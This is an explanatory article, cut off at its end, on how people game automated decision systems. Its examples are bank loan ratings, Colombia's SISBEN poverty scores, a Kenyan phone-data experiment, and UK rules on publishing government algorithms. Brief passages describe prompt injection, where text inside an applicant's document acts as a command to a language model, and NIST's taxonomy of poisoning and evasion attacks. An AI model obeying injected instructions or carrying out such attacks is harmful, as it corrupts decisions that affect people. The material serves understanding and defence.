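# Interference with automated decision systems and how to limit it

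## What interference with a decision system is, and where it enters

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision, or that produces a score, ranking or recommendation that a person uses to decide. Banks use such systems to grant loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Interference is a deliberate change to the system's inputs, training data or outputs that makes its decisions serve their purpose less well. A loan applicant who invents savings interferes with a credit check, and so does a bank clerk who enters a smaller debt than the applicant has. Software bugs and unintended biases do not count as interference. They can do as much damage, but nobody is trying to reintroduce them after they are fixed.

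The operator is the organisation that runs the system and relies on its decisions. Operators have many defences against interference, but these often burden honest people as well.

### One loan application, from data to decision

Consumer credit is a good first case because one bank's records preserve every attempt to get an application approved. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses data on 242,011 loan applications that a major European bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected every application rated worse than a cut-off. The rating combined an external credit score, a score for traits such as age and sex, scores for any savings account or earlier loan at the bank, and a financial score based on income,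 expenses, assets and liabilities. The officer could not overrule a rejection, but could change the entries and request a new rating.

Someone can alter a decision like this at several points. The earliest is the training data, the records of past loans with known outcomes that lenders commonly use to build a scoring model. Planting false records there (data poisoning) changes the scoring rule and therefore the score of every later applicant. The next is the input, the details of one application, where a false figure changes that one decision but not the rule.

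Only some decision software can be attacked through the instructions it processes. A scoring formula takes in numbers and contains no instructions for an applicant to hijack, but a language model that processes an applicant's letter can be vulnerable. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so text inside a document can work as a command (prompt injection).

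The last place interference can enter is the output, where someone can change the stored score or make a decision that goes against it. Deciding against the score, called an override, is not interference in itself, since the person may be correcting the software's mistake. The European bank allowed no overrides, and its officers manipulated the input instead.

### Who can reach which point

The affected party is the person or organisation the system decides about. Affected parties mostly influence the input, through their own forms, documents and conduct. A third party is someone who is neither the affected party nor the operator but gains from changing the decision. Examples are a restaurant that posts bad reviews of a competitor to lower its rating, and an outsider who buys up web domains from which a developer collects training data.

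The operator's own staff have access to more of the system than anyone else. At the European bank, loan officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary. The bonus rose with the volume of loans they made, whether or not borrowers defaulted. The officers requested 442,255 ratings for the 242,011 applications. In May 2009 one officer entered a €4,000 loan for a customer with a monthly income of €1,900 and liabilities of €23,000. The application was rated 12 and failed, because the highest passing rating was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the liabilities to €10,000, which gave a passing rating of 11. The officer then tried liabilities of €19,000, got another failing rating, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

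Two findings count against the idea that repeated attempts only meant officers were taking more care over borderline cases. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 and left sales targets unchanged, the jump in repeat attempts moved to the new cut-off. Berg and colleagues also found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of extra attempts was associated with a 10–15 percent rise in the default rate, after controlling for features of the loan, the customer and the officer. Defaults were also higher where the officer spent less time on each attempt. The bank checked documents only in random samples afterwards, and its official records kept only the final attempt. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), keeps the central conclusion that officers paid by volume manipulate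 ratings even when the ratings are based only on recorded data.

### Why decision systems rely on proxies

A lender can't observe on the day of an application whether the applicant will repay, so it uses proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for the quality it cares about. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018), a law review article, argues that the only alternative to proxies is to stop telling people apart, for instance by holding a lottery. Human decision-makers use proxies too, but they apply them less consistently, which makes software an easier target for systematic interference.

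Gaming means changing the proxy without changing the quality it stands for. In Bambauer and Zarsky's example, a health insurer scores customers on their food purchases and on step counts from a Fitbit activity tracker. A customer can improve the score by exercising and eating well, which also improves their health, or by buying carrots they never eat and strapping the Fitbit to their dog, which does not.

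Cofone and Strandburg (2019) point out in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that proxies also come in layers. The recorded inputs are used to predict a value, such as the chance of a missed payment within two years, and that prediction is itself a proxy for what the lender ultimately wants, a good customer. Sax and Wang (2025) observe in *From threat to opportunity* that people outside the operator can seldom change anything except the inputs. However, they can learn a lot about how the inputs are weighted. In the FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the United States, payment history counts for 35 percent, amounts owed for 30, length of credit history for 15, and new credit and credit mix for 10 each. The score's owner sells consumers a report that explains these weights, along with a simulator for trying 24 different actions.

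Scholars disagree about how much gaming follows. Bambauer and Zarsky think that everybody does it. Cofone and Strandburg hold that people can game a decision only in a narrow range of situations, and they ask how closely the proxy is tied to the ideal criterion, how easily the person can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a mistaken decision. Sinclair, a research fellow at the Public Law Project in Britain, adds that nobody can game a fixed trait such as height, that self-reported facts are the easiest to game, and that independent verification greatly reduces the risk. The loan data support the point about ease, because cuts to an applicant's recorded costs and liabilities, which are easier to fake than extra income or assets, were associated with higher default rates. They also show that verification has to happen before the loan is paid out. The bank had salary certificates on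 file, but nobody compared them with the entries in time.

Keeping the rules of a decision system secret does not stop people from trying to influence its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that applicants who do not know the rule will still open or close cards and accounts in the hope of a better score. Operators often conclude that they should keep their rules secret, but this is disputed.

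### Honest improvement and lawful challenge

An applicant who pays off a debt raises their credit score and also becomes a safer borrower. This is improvement, and lenders have good reason to encourage it. Whether an act is improvement or gaming depends on more than the act itself. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when future home buyers start using credit cards and paying them off purely to build a record, because this does not make them more responsible debtors. A buyer who learned to budget along the way would be harder to classify.

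Machine learning researchers study the same distinction as strategic classification. In the classical model, a person can change observable features with some effort or expense, and does so when the better decision is worth it. The true label (will repay, will not repay) is assumed to stay fixed, so every response counts as manipulation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops this assumption and lets some changes in features alter the label as well. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers a bank that wants to make as many loans as possible without lending to unqualified people, when applicants may either game or improve. In one version, each person picks the easiest criterion on offer, so a good criterion is one that people find easiest to meet by becoming qualified. Institutions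 can also make applications more demanding. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes this response as an extra burden on applicants, and it falls on honest applicants too.

Lawful challenge is different again, because a person who contests a decision openly asks the operator to reconsider it and may well make it more accurate. European Union law now gives borrowers specific means to do this, under a new consumer credit directive that member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Where a credit check involves automated processing, the consumer can obtain human intervention, according to the European Parliament's summary. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to state one's view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*.

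Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, disputes the line between challenge and gaming, arguing that gaming is a legitimate way to contest decisions in insurance, health and welfare. That may be just, particularly where the official route is slow or closed, but a false entry affects accuracy in the same way whether or not it is justified.

### Moves and countermoves

Bambauer and Zarsky divide what affected parties can do into avoidance, alteration and obfuscation. Avoidance means staying out of the system's view, as smugglers do when they choose roads without checkpoints. Alteration takes two forms. With altered conduct, the person behaves differently and the system records the behaviour correctly. For example, a borrower whose lender tracks phone location leaves the phone at home before visiting a casino. With altered input, the record is false, as when someone understates their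 income on a tax return. The distinction is blurry, and putting a Fitbit on a dog could count as either.

Obfuscation floods the system with misleading data, often through many people acting together. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, amid rumours that police were using check-ins to identify protesters. A check-in was then useless as evidence that someone was at the protest, even for people who had taken no part in the effort.

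Designers can respond to gaming by adding more proxies or some randomness, changing the model often, hiding it and making it harder to probe, gathering data from more or better sources, or shifting weight to features that people cannot easily change. Bambauer and Zarsky doubt that any of these will restore the accuracy the system would have had without gaming, and most of them shift the errors onto other people. Giving weight to postcode or occupation counts against people in poor neighbourhoods and manual jobs. Frequent changes deter casual gaming of the system but reward people with the resources to keep working out the new rules. Gathering more data costs money and can lead to overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Better measurement can benefit everyone, though. When Fitbit's engineers improved the step counter to defeat cheats, it also stopped overcounting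 honest users' steps.

### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

Security researchers study the same problem from the attacker's side. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It covers predictive AI, which assigns a class or a number, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. For each, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

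Interference with decisions falls mainly under one attacker goal, the integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a system perform badly at its intended task and give the result the attacker wants. Attackers do this to predictive systems through evasion, which changes the item being assessed, or through poisoning during training. Against generative systems, they can also use prompt injection. The other goals matter less here. An availability breakdown keeps users from timely and reliable service, a privacy compromise leaks data or details of the model, and misuse enablement gets a generative model to produce what its owner has restricted. Privacy attacks can still help an attacker interfere with decisions, because an attacker who has reconstructed a model can plan evasion against it more effectively.

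The taxonomy's list of attacker capabilities includes control over training data, inputs, source code and the model, but omits an employee's ability to disregard a correct score. The taxonomy also describes the limits of defences. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary cases, and no security proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Real attackers may not need sophisticated methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

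### Counting changed decisions

Reports of interference tend to count attempts. Vassilev and colleagues cite more than 80,000 attempts, found by the identity-checking company ID.me in the second half of 2020, to fool the checks that several US state agencies used for unemployment benefits. That count is a poor guide to how many false claimants got through, and it would rise if the company just got better at detecting attempts.

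A more useful measure of effectiveness is the number of decisions that interference made worse. Researchers can't directly observe what a decision would have been without interference, so they look at outcomes such as loan defaults. But a bad loan does not by itself prove that anyone falsified an entry. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied an experiment in which a bank began to pay loan officers by volume. Defaults rose by 24 percent and the bank's default model lost its predictive power, but the study attributes this to officers overlooking unfavourable impressions that no form records.

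The usefulness of a check against interference depends on the base rate, recall and precision. In a made-up example, a lender receives 10,000 applications, and 100 of them overstate the applicant's income. The base rate, or how common the problem is among all the items checked, is 1 percent. An automatic check flags 90 of the 100, so its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90 percent. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest applications, or 5 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are true cases, is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. If 1,000 applications overstated income, the same check would flag 900 of them and 450 honest ones, and its precision would be 67 percent.

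Suppose also that the false income changes the decision in only 40 of the original 100 cases, because the other 60 applicants would have received the same decision with their true income. With no check, the lender makes 40 wrong decisions. A check that catches nine in ten of those prevents 36. If the lender refused everyone it flagged, it could turn away as many as 495 honest applicants. If staff review the flagged files instead, they read 585 files to prevent those 36 errors.

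Interference can also shift the base rate. Bambauer and Zarsky note that drug rings take another road once they learn which highway the police watch. If the police keep stopping cars on the first highway by the same criteria, a larger share of the drivers they search are innocent.

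## Poverty scores in Colombia and a field experiment in Kenya

In the 1990s Colombia began to use a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Surviving records suggest that local officials manipulated the score by changing the answers the software used to calculate it, much as the European bank's loan officers manipulated credit ratings. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people whom municipalities interviewed in towns and cities between 1994 and 2003.

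The system, SISBEN (from the Spanish for System of Beneficiary Selection), is a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a family is from facts an interviewer can see or ask about, instead of from income alone. The formula used about 24 answers on utilities, housing, education, and family make-up and income to give a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). An urban family qualified for the insurance with a score of 47 or below. After 2002, other programmes, such as housing improvements and food for the elderly, used the score too.

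The central government designed the questionnaire and the software, but the municipalities decided when to hold the interviews, sent out the interviewers and entered the answers. A mayor's staff therefore had much the same access as the bank's loan officers. The mayor also had a motive to interfere, because families who gained insurance might offer their votes in return.

### The jump at 47

At first, many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify. Municipalities carried out more interviews than usual before mayoral elections, most visibly in 1997. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal administrators the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Meanwhile, residents were learning that they needed a low score to qualify.

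If the records were honest, about as many people should score just above 47 as just below it, since nothing about real poverty changes at that number. There was no clear break until 1997. From 1998 the number of people dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew larger up to 2003. In the published version of their paper, Camacho and Conover (2011) describe the earlier timing of interviews as strategic and the later drop as corrupt.

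They also tested explanations other than manipulation. They counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score and found no break at 47, so the formula does not create the jump by itself. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 show no jump under the same formula, which counts against the explanation that a recession in 1999 made people poorer. The mix of neighbourhoods that municipalities visited stayed about the same, which counts against the explanation that they became better at finding poor ones. More poverty or better targeting would also shift the whole distribution towards lower scores, without a break exactly at the cut-off.

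### Who changed the scores, and how many

When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores. Whoever lowered the scores had mostly altered the answers and let the software calculate the scores from them. A few municipalities changed scores more crudely, recording zeros or whole numbers that the formula could not have produced from the answers.

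One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. Every interview had the same supervisor and data entry person, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. Neighbours copying each other, or interviewers selling answers door to door, probably could not have produced this without a supervisor noticing.

Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the respondents to the 1993 household survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. Camacho and Conover estimate that many more people had altered scores, about three million in a country of some 40 million. That equals a third of the number who should have qualified, and they put the cost at about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.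 Their estimate, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, does not separate manipulation by officials from manipulation by households. Some families reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview.

The evidence for a political motive comes from elections. In the six months before an election, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a jump 0.18 standard deviations larger. This relationship disappeared outside the campaign months, so lasting differences between municipalities are unlikely to explain it. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or run for another office later. Jumps were slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, but these links were weak.

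Officials lowered scores but did not raise them, so no poor family lost its eligibility directly. Camacho and Conover accept that the manipulation could have done good if the people it made eligible were truly in need. If those people were not, they used money that could have helped poorer families.

In 2003 the government began a second census with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. New guidelines also limited interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. A secret formula makes it harder for an official to aim just below the cut-off but does not stop a family from hiding its possessions. In 2008 Bottia, Cardona and Medina documented manipulation by individuals in the second census.

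### Strategic classification, step by step

Camacho and Conover explain the switch from extra interviews to false answers by pointing to the release of the formula, which made cheating much easier. In their model, a mayor lowers more scores when the race is close and fewer when cheating is harder.

The theory of strategic classification applies similar reasoning to the people a system judges. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters gave it its standard form in 2016, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) restates. The operator first commits to a rule *f*, which accepts or refuses people based on their features. Each person knows the rule. Someone with true features *x* shows the features *x′* that maximise *f(x′) − λc(x, x′)*, where *c* is the cost of the change and *λ* is the weight given to that cost. The operator anticipates these choices and picks the rule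 that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits first and the other reacts.

Suppose that applicants gain 1 from being accepted and lose 0.1 for each point they fake, and that they are willing to fake points as long as the total loss is no greater than the gain. They will then fake up to 10 points. Suppose also that people deserve acceptance if their true score is 50 or more. If the operator publishes a cut-off of 50, everyone with a true score in the forties can reach it, and the operator accepts them by mistake. An operator who expects this publishes a cut-off of 60 instead. Someone with a true score of 49 would have to fake 11 points and lose 1.1, so they don't try. Someone with a true score of 50 needs only 10 points, so everyone who deserves acceptance can still get it.

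This works only if faking costs everyone the same. Applicants whose cost is 0.2 a point can add at most 5 points, so the operator now wrongly refuses those with true scores from 50 to 54. A cut-off of 55 would be right for this group, but it would let in people with lower costs whose true scores are from 45 to 49. The table gives the lowest true score accepted under each cut-off, which should always be 50.

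| Published cut-off | Faking costs 0.1 a point | Faking costs 0.2 a point | Never fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 55 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

A good rule is hard to find when there are many features and the costs are complicated. Hardt and colleagues proved that designing a near-optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) explain in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. These theorems hold for people who behave as the model assumes.

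### The burden on honest applicants

The last column of the table shows how the higher cut-off burdens qualified people. The cut-off gives the right result only if they fake as well. An applicant with a true score of 55 already deserves acceptance but has to spend 0.5 on looking like a 60. One with a true score of 50 has to spend the whole value of being accepted. Anyone in the fifties who refuses to fake, or doesn't know that others do, loses the loan or the benefit.

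If Colombia had responded in this way, it would have lowered its cut-off to below 47, because families needed a low score to qualify. Officials could have kept entering whatever answers were necessary, while honest families just under 47 would have lost their insurance. Moving the cut-off makes little sense when people can manipulate scores with almost no effort.

The burden can also build up over time. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* models a population of lenders that can be lenient, moderate or strict, and applicants who copy whatever has worked for others. Qualified applicants can leave their application as it is or work to improve it further, and unqualified ones can fake with little effort or put in more effort to become qualified. Lenders in the model tend to become strict, accepting only people who were already qualified and have worked to improve further. Better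 detection of faking reduces this burden. Telling rejected applicants what they would have to change to qualify also reduces it, but may lead to cycles in which applicants fake more whenever lenders relax. These results come from a mathematical model that leaves out competition between applicants for a limited number of places, which can push people to fake just because others do.

### Measuring what it costs to fake

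To choose a better rule, an operator needs to know how hard it is to fake and how much that varies between people. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Kenya, then tested a rule based on the results. To their knowledge, nobody had tried such a rule before on real people with something to gain.

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app scores loan applicants on how they use their phones. At the time, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Cheating was already a problem for lenders. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's scoring rule and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so their app paid rewards instead. With the Busara Center in Nairobi, they installed the app on 1,557 people's phones. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls and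 texts, battery level and use of other apps.

In some weeks participants used their phones as usual, which showed their natural behaviour. In others the app offered a reward for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random. A few participants instead lost money for each call or text.

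In the model, the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, so moving *d* units away from one's habits costs *½cd²*. A person who earns *β* for each unit keeps changing the behaviour until one more unit would cost *β*, which happens at *d = β/c*. The researchers set *β* and observed *d*, so they could estimate *c*. For outgoing texts, *c* was about 0.035, with money measured in US cents, so a reward of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, *c* was 0.48, so the same reward per call should produce only about two extra calls a week.

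Incoming messages and calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones. Complicated patterns, such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day, were also harder to manipulate. People differed in how easily they could manipulate their phone use, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### How the adjusted rule works

An ordinary prediction rule uses data collected before anyone had a reason to change their behaviour. If *y* is the payment a person should get, given their true income, and *x* is a behaviour such as the number of calls they make, the ordinary method chooses a constant *α* and a weight *β* to minimise the average of *(y − α − βx)²*. The adjusted method replaces *x* with *x + β/c*, the behaviour the researchers expect once the rule is in force, and minimises the average of *(y − α − β(x + β/c))²*. A larger weight gives people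 a stronger reason to change the behaviour, and the adjusted method takes this into account when choosing *β*.

If everyone had the same *c*, everyone would shift by the same amount, and the operator could subtract it from each prediction. Differences between people cause the difficulty, as in the example with two costs. The researchers could not see how good each new person would be at manipulation, so they averaged the error over many random draws from the range of abilities they had estimated. As a result, the method generally puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change.

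For income, the ordinary rule added 0.625 shillings for each outgoing call and 0.065 for each incoming text, and subtracted 0.395 for each outgoing text. The researchers fitted it with LASSO, a standard method that drops weak predictors. The adjusted rule still gave calls the most weight, adding 0.542 for each outgoing call, but subtracted only 0.107 for each outgoing text. It ignored incoming texts and subtracted 0.121 for each text in the evening, a behaviour that is somewhat harder to manipulate. The researchers limited every rule to three behaviours so that people could understand it on a small screen.

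### Results with hidden and published rules

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomised whether the app used the ordinary or the adjusted rule, and whether people learned only which trait earned the payment or also saw the full formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

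The table shows how far payments were from what people should have received, averaged over all the traits. The figures are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical size of an error but give extra weight to large ones.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

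When people knew the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11 percent smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). When the formula was hidden, the error was only 2 percent smaller, which could easily be chance. For income alone, the difference was not statistically significant even when people knew the formula. The adjusted rule also did slightly worse on natural behaviour, so an operator who uses it loses a little accuracy if nobody manipulates.

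Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. If an operator published and also switched to the adjusted rule, error would be only 9.3 percent higher than with the ordinary rule hidden, and about 11 percent higher than with the adjusted rule hidden. Publication made decisions less accurate with either rule, although Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* that an operator gains from publishing under some conditions.

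Hiding the formula worked mainly because people guessed wrong. Only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the hidden rules rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when people could see the formula. But the experiment tested secrecy over short periods, and the researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule for a trait after showing them a formula for it. A real lender's customers can keep experimenting and tell each other what works.

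Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income, so the experiment compared two weak predictors. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) disclose in their online appendix that they chose traits partly because the two rules differed enough for them, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They note that this favours traits whose rules are sensitive to manipulation, so the average advantage is probably larger than it would be for a random set of traits. On the other hand, the rules participants faced relied on preliminary cost estimates, and some contained a coding error. The typical rule still had about 90 percent of the improvement the researchers expected from the corrected version.

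The Kenya experiment measured real changes in behavior, since participants had to make the calls and send the texts. In Colombia, an official could type in a different answer, and the main deterrent was the risk of getting caught. The same method could in principle account for that deterrent, but no one can measure it by randomly assigning people small rewards.

### Why retraining is a poor substitute

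Operators commonly deal with manipulation by periodically retraining the rule on new data. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, this failed badly. An ordinary rule using three behaviours had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to build it and 4,198 after people responded. Retraining shifted the weight to other behaviours, and people then changed those instead. Further retraining brought back the first rule, and the process kept alternating between rules that relied heavily on the most easily faked behaviour and rules that hardly used it. Each new rule looked accurate on the data used to build it. The adjusted rule had an error of 6.86. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show how severe the problem can get. When they simulated retraining using the Kenyan figures for how hard each behaviour was to fake, it came close to the adjusted rule after about four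 rounds and then got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence.

Faster retraining may not help either. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, lenders that retrain more quickly can end up with most unqualified applicants faking their qualifications.

Another common response is to drop every behaviour that is easy to change. In the Kenyan simulations, this made rules harder to manipulate but discarded useful information, and in extreme cases left nothing that predicted the trait well enough to use.

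An operator that can't run an experiment could ask people to guess the costs of changing each behaviour. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online survey workers, how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The correlation between their answers and the measured costs was only 0.30. In a simulation where people knew the formula, a rule based on these guesses still did much better than the ordinary rule at predicting income, but it made almost no difference for intelligence.

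### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

An operator can decline to decide doubtful cases automatically, which usually means that a person reviews them. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds this option, called abstention, to the strategic classification game. The paper proves that an operator that uses abstention optimally never does worse than one without it, whatever a review costs, because never abstaining is one of the available choices. An operator that sends the wrong cases to review can still do worse than if it had never abstained.

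Abstention can also deter faking, because an applicant has to get past the whole range of doubtful scores. In one of their examples, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and everyone above 0 is qualified. Suppose that applicants are willing to move their score by at most 1. With a plain cut-off at 0, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes and gets in, which is a quarter of all applicants. If the operator instead leaves scores between −1 and 1 undecided, those people would have to move their scores by more than 1 to be accepted, so they stop faking and go to review. If the loss from a review is a fifth of the loss from a wrong decision, the operator's average loss per applicant falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

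In the earlier example with a fair cut-off of 50, the operator could refuse people below 40, accept those at 60 or above and review the rest. The applicants at 50 to 54 who find faking hard would then get a review instead of a refusal. However, qualified people who can fake their way up to 60 would still have a reason to, because in the model, an undecided case is worth nothing to the applicant. That reason is weaker if reviews are fair and quick. But if reviewers are easy to fool, some unqualified people may start faking again to impress them.

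The deterrent also depends on faking being fairly difficult. If anyone can get any score they want, as the Colombian officials apparently could, a range of doubtful scores will not stop them. Alkarmi and colleagues supported their argument with proofs and simulations but did not test it on people.

### When costs change and people don't calculate

The operator's decisions can change the costs of faking. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The following year's applicants therefore faced different costs, partly because of the colleges' decision.

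Alhanouti and colleagues model an operator that makes decisions in two rounds. In the first round it knows how hard manipulation currently is, but only a range for how hard it could be in the second, and that range depends on the rule it chooses now. It looks for the rule with the best total result in the worst plausible case. In numerical experiments, again without applicants, the data were artificial or based partly on real admissions statistics. The operator accepted somewhat worse decisions in the first round for better ones in the second, and it also made later manipulation harder. In Colombia the reverse happened by accident, when the pamphlet of 1997 made every later manipulation easier.

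People may also not weigh gains and losses as the model assumes. Lv and colleagues draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and give too much weight to small chances. An applicant may therefore give up on faking that would have helped them, or fake far more than they needed to.

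Lv and colleagues prove that both errors make a rule built for perfectly rational applicants less accurate when the amount of faking differs enough from what the operator expects. If people fake less than expected, the needlessly high cut-off excludes qualified people who never changed anything, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. If people fake more than expected, unqualified applicants get past the higher cut-off, which they call under-defence. They propose building the psychological biases into the model of how people respond, and they tested this approach on synthetic and real-world datasets.

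The Kenyan results suggest that over-defence is a practical risk. Participants responded less to penalties than to rewards, although the model treats the two alike. The model predicted that the ordinary rule's error would rise to $7.78 when people knew the formula, but it was actually $4.64. For the adjusted rule, the prediction of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. The researchers could also change the model's assumption about how much people vary in their ability to manipulate. When they set this variation far too high, the model predicted the rules' performance less accurately than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour.

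## The British government's register of algorithms and the case for secrecy

Colombia kept its second poverty formula secret after officials exploited the first. The British government instead requires central government bodies to publish a record describing each algorithm that affects decisions about the public, but lets them leave out details that would help people cheat. How much they may leave out depends on freedom of information law, and British tribunals have ruled on several refusals to release information about algorithms.

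### Who must publish, and what

The register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2022 and made compulsory for its departments in February 2024. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies the requirement to all government departments and to agencies that serve the public or regularly deal with it. Seventeen departments had to comply first, including the tax authority (HMRC), the Home Office, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits. The government only recommends the standard to the rest of the public sector.

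A body must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions about particular people or organisations, or that interacts directly with the public. The tool does not have to make the final decision. The duty covers a risk score that helps customs officers choose what to search, but not a forecast of road use. It applies from the pilot stage, and the body must update the record when it retires the tool.

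The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for public bodies, divides each record into two tiers. The first gives the general public a few sentences on what the tool does and why the body uses it, with a contact address. In a fictional example, a council explains that its software assigns children to secondary schools by applying admissions criteria such as distance and special needs. The second tier is for readers such as journalists and campaign groups, and covers who is responsible for the tool, any outside supplier, the technical design and the data. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

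### What a department may leave out

The guidance warns that too much detail about a fraud detection tool could help someone change their behaviour to avoid triggering an alert. The government usually recommends describing the technical design and data in more general terms, while still explaining how staff use the tool. It would rather a department publish a record with some fields blanked out, and a brief reason for each, than publish no record. If a department can't publish anything, the government still recommends completing a record for internal use.

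In its exemptions policy of December 2024, the UK government asks departments to imagine that someone has requested a tool's full record under the Freedom of Information Act. If the department would release the whole record, it should publish it in full. If it would black out some parts, it should remove those parts or make them less specific. It should publish nothing only if it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, which the government expects to be rare.

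The policy includes two sample entries for a withheld field, which would normally state whether the developers used each dataset to train, validate or test the tool. One reads "EXEMPT: National security". In the other, the department names the legal exemption and explains that details of the datasets could help malicious people evade or game the tool and so endanger the country's defences. Neither entry identifies the data, but the second lets readers see what harm the department fears and question whether it is likely.

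A department can refuse a freedom of information request that would cost too much to answer, but the government does not let departments withhold register records on that ground, because each tool needs only one record. The *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023) decision by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates such requests, concerned the DWP's model for detecting fraud in benefit advances. The DWP first argued that disclosure would hinder the fight against crime, then switched to the cost limit, which the ICO accepted. In July 2026 the DWP was again able to rely on cost, in the First-tier Tribunal's *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* explains that the case concerned the algorithm that sets the order in which people receive notices to move to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

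The UK government is less sympathetic to secrecy as a protection against hackers. In its guidance, it calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and argues that if a record would expose a tool to attack, the tool very probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. This argument is less convincing for gaming, because engineers can often fix a software flaw, but a department may have no better proxy to replace one that people can fake.

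### Sham marriages and the five missing criteria

Most of the disputes about gaming concern an exemption that lets a public body withhold information if releasing it would, or would be likely to, make it harder to prevent or detect crime. The public interest in withholding the information must also outweigh the public interest in releasing it. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, and after that to the Upper Tribunal on points of law. A body that releases information to one requester is in effect releasing it to everyone, and can't attach conditions.

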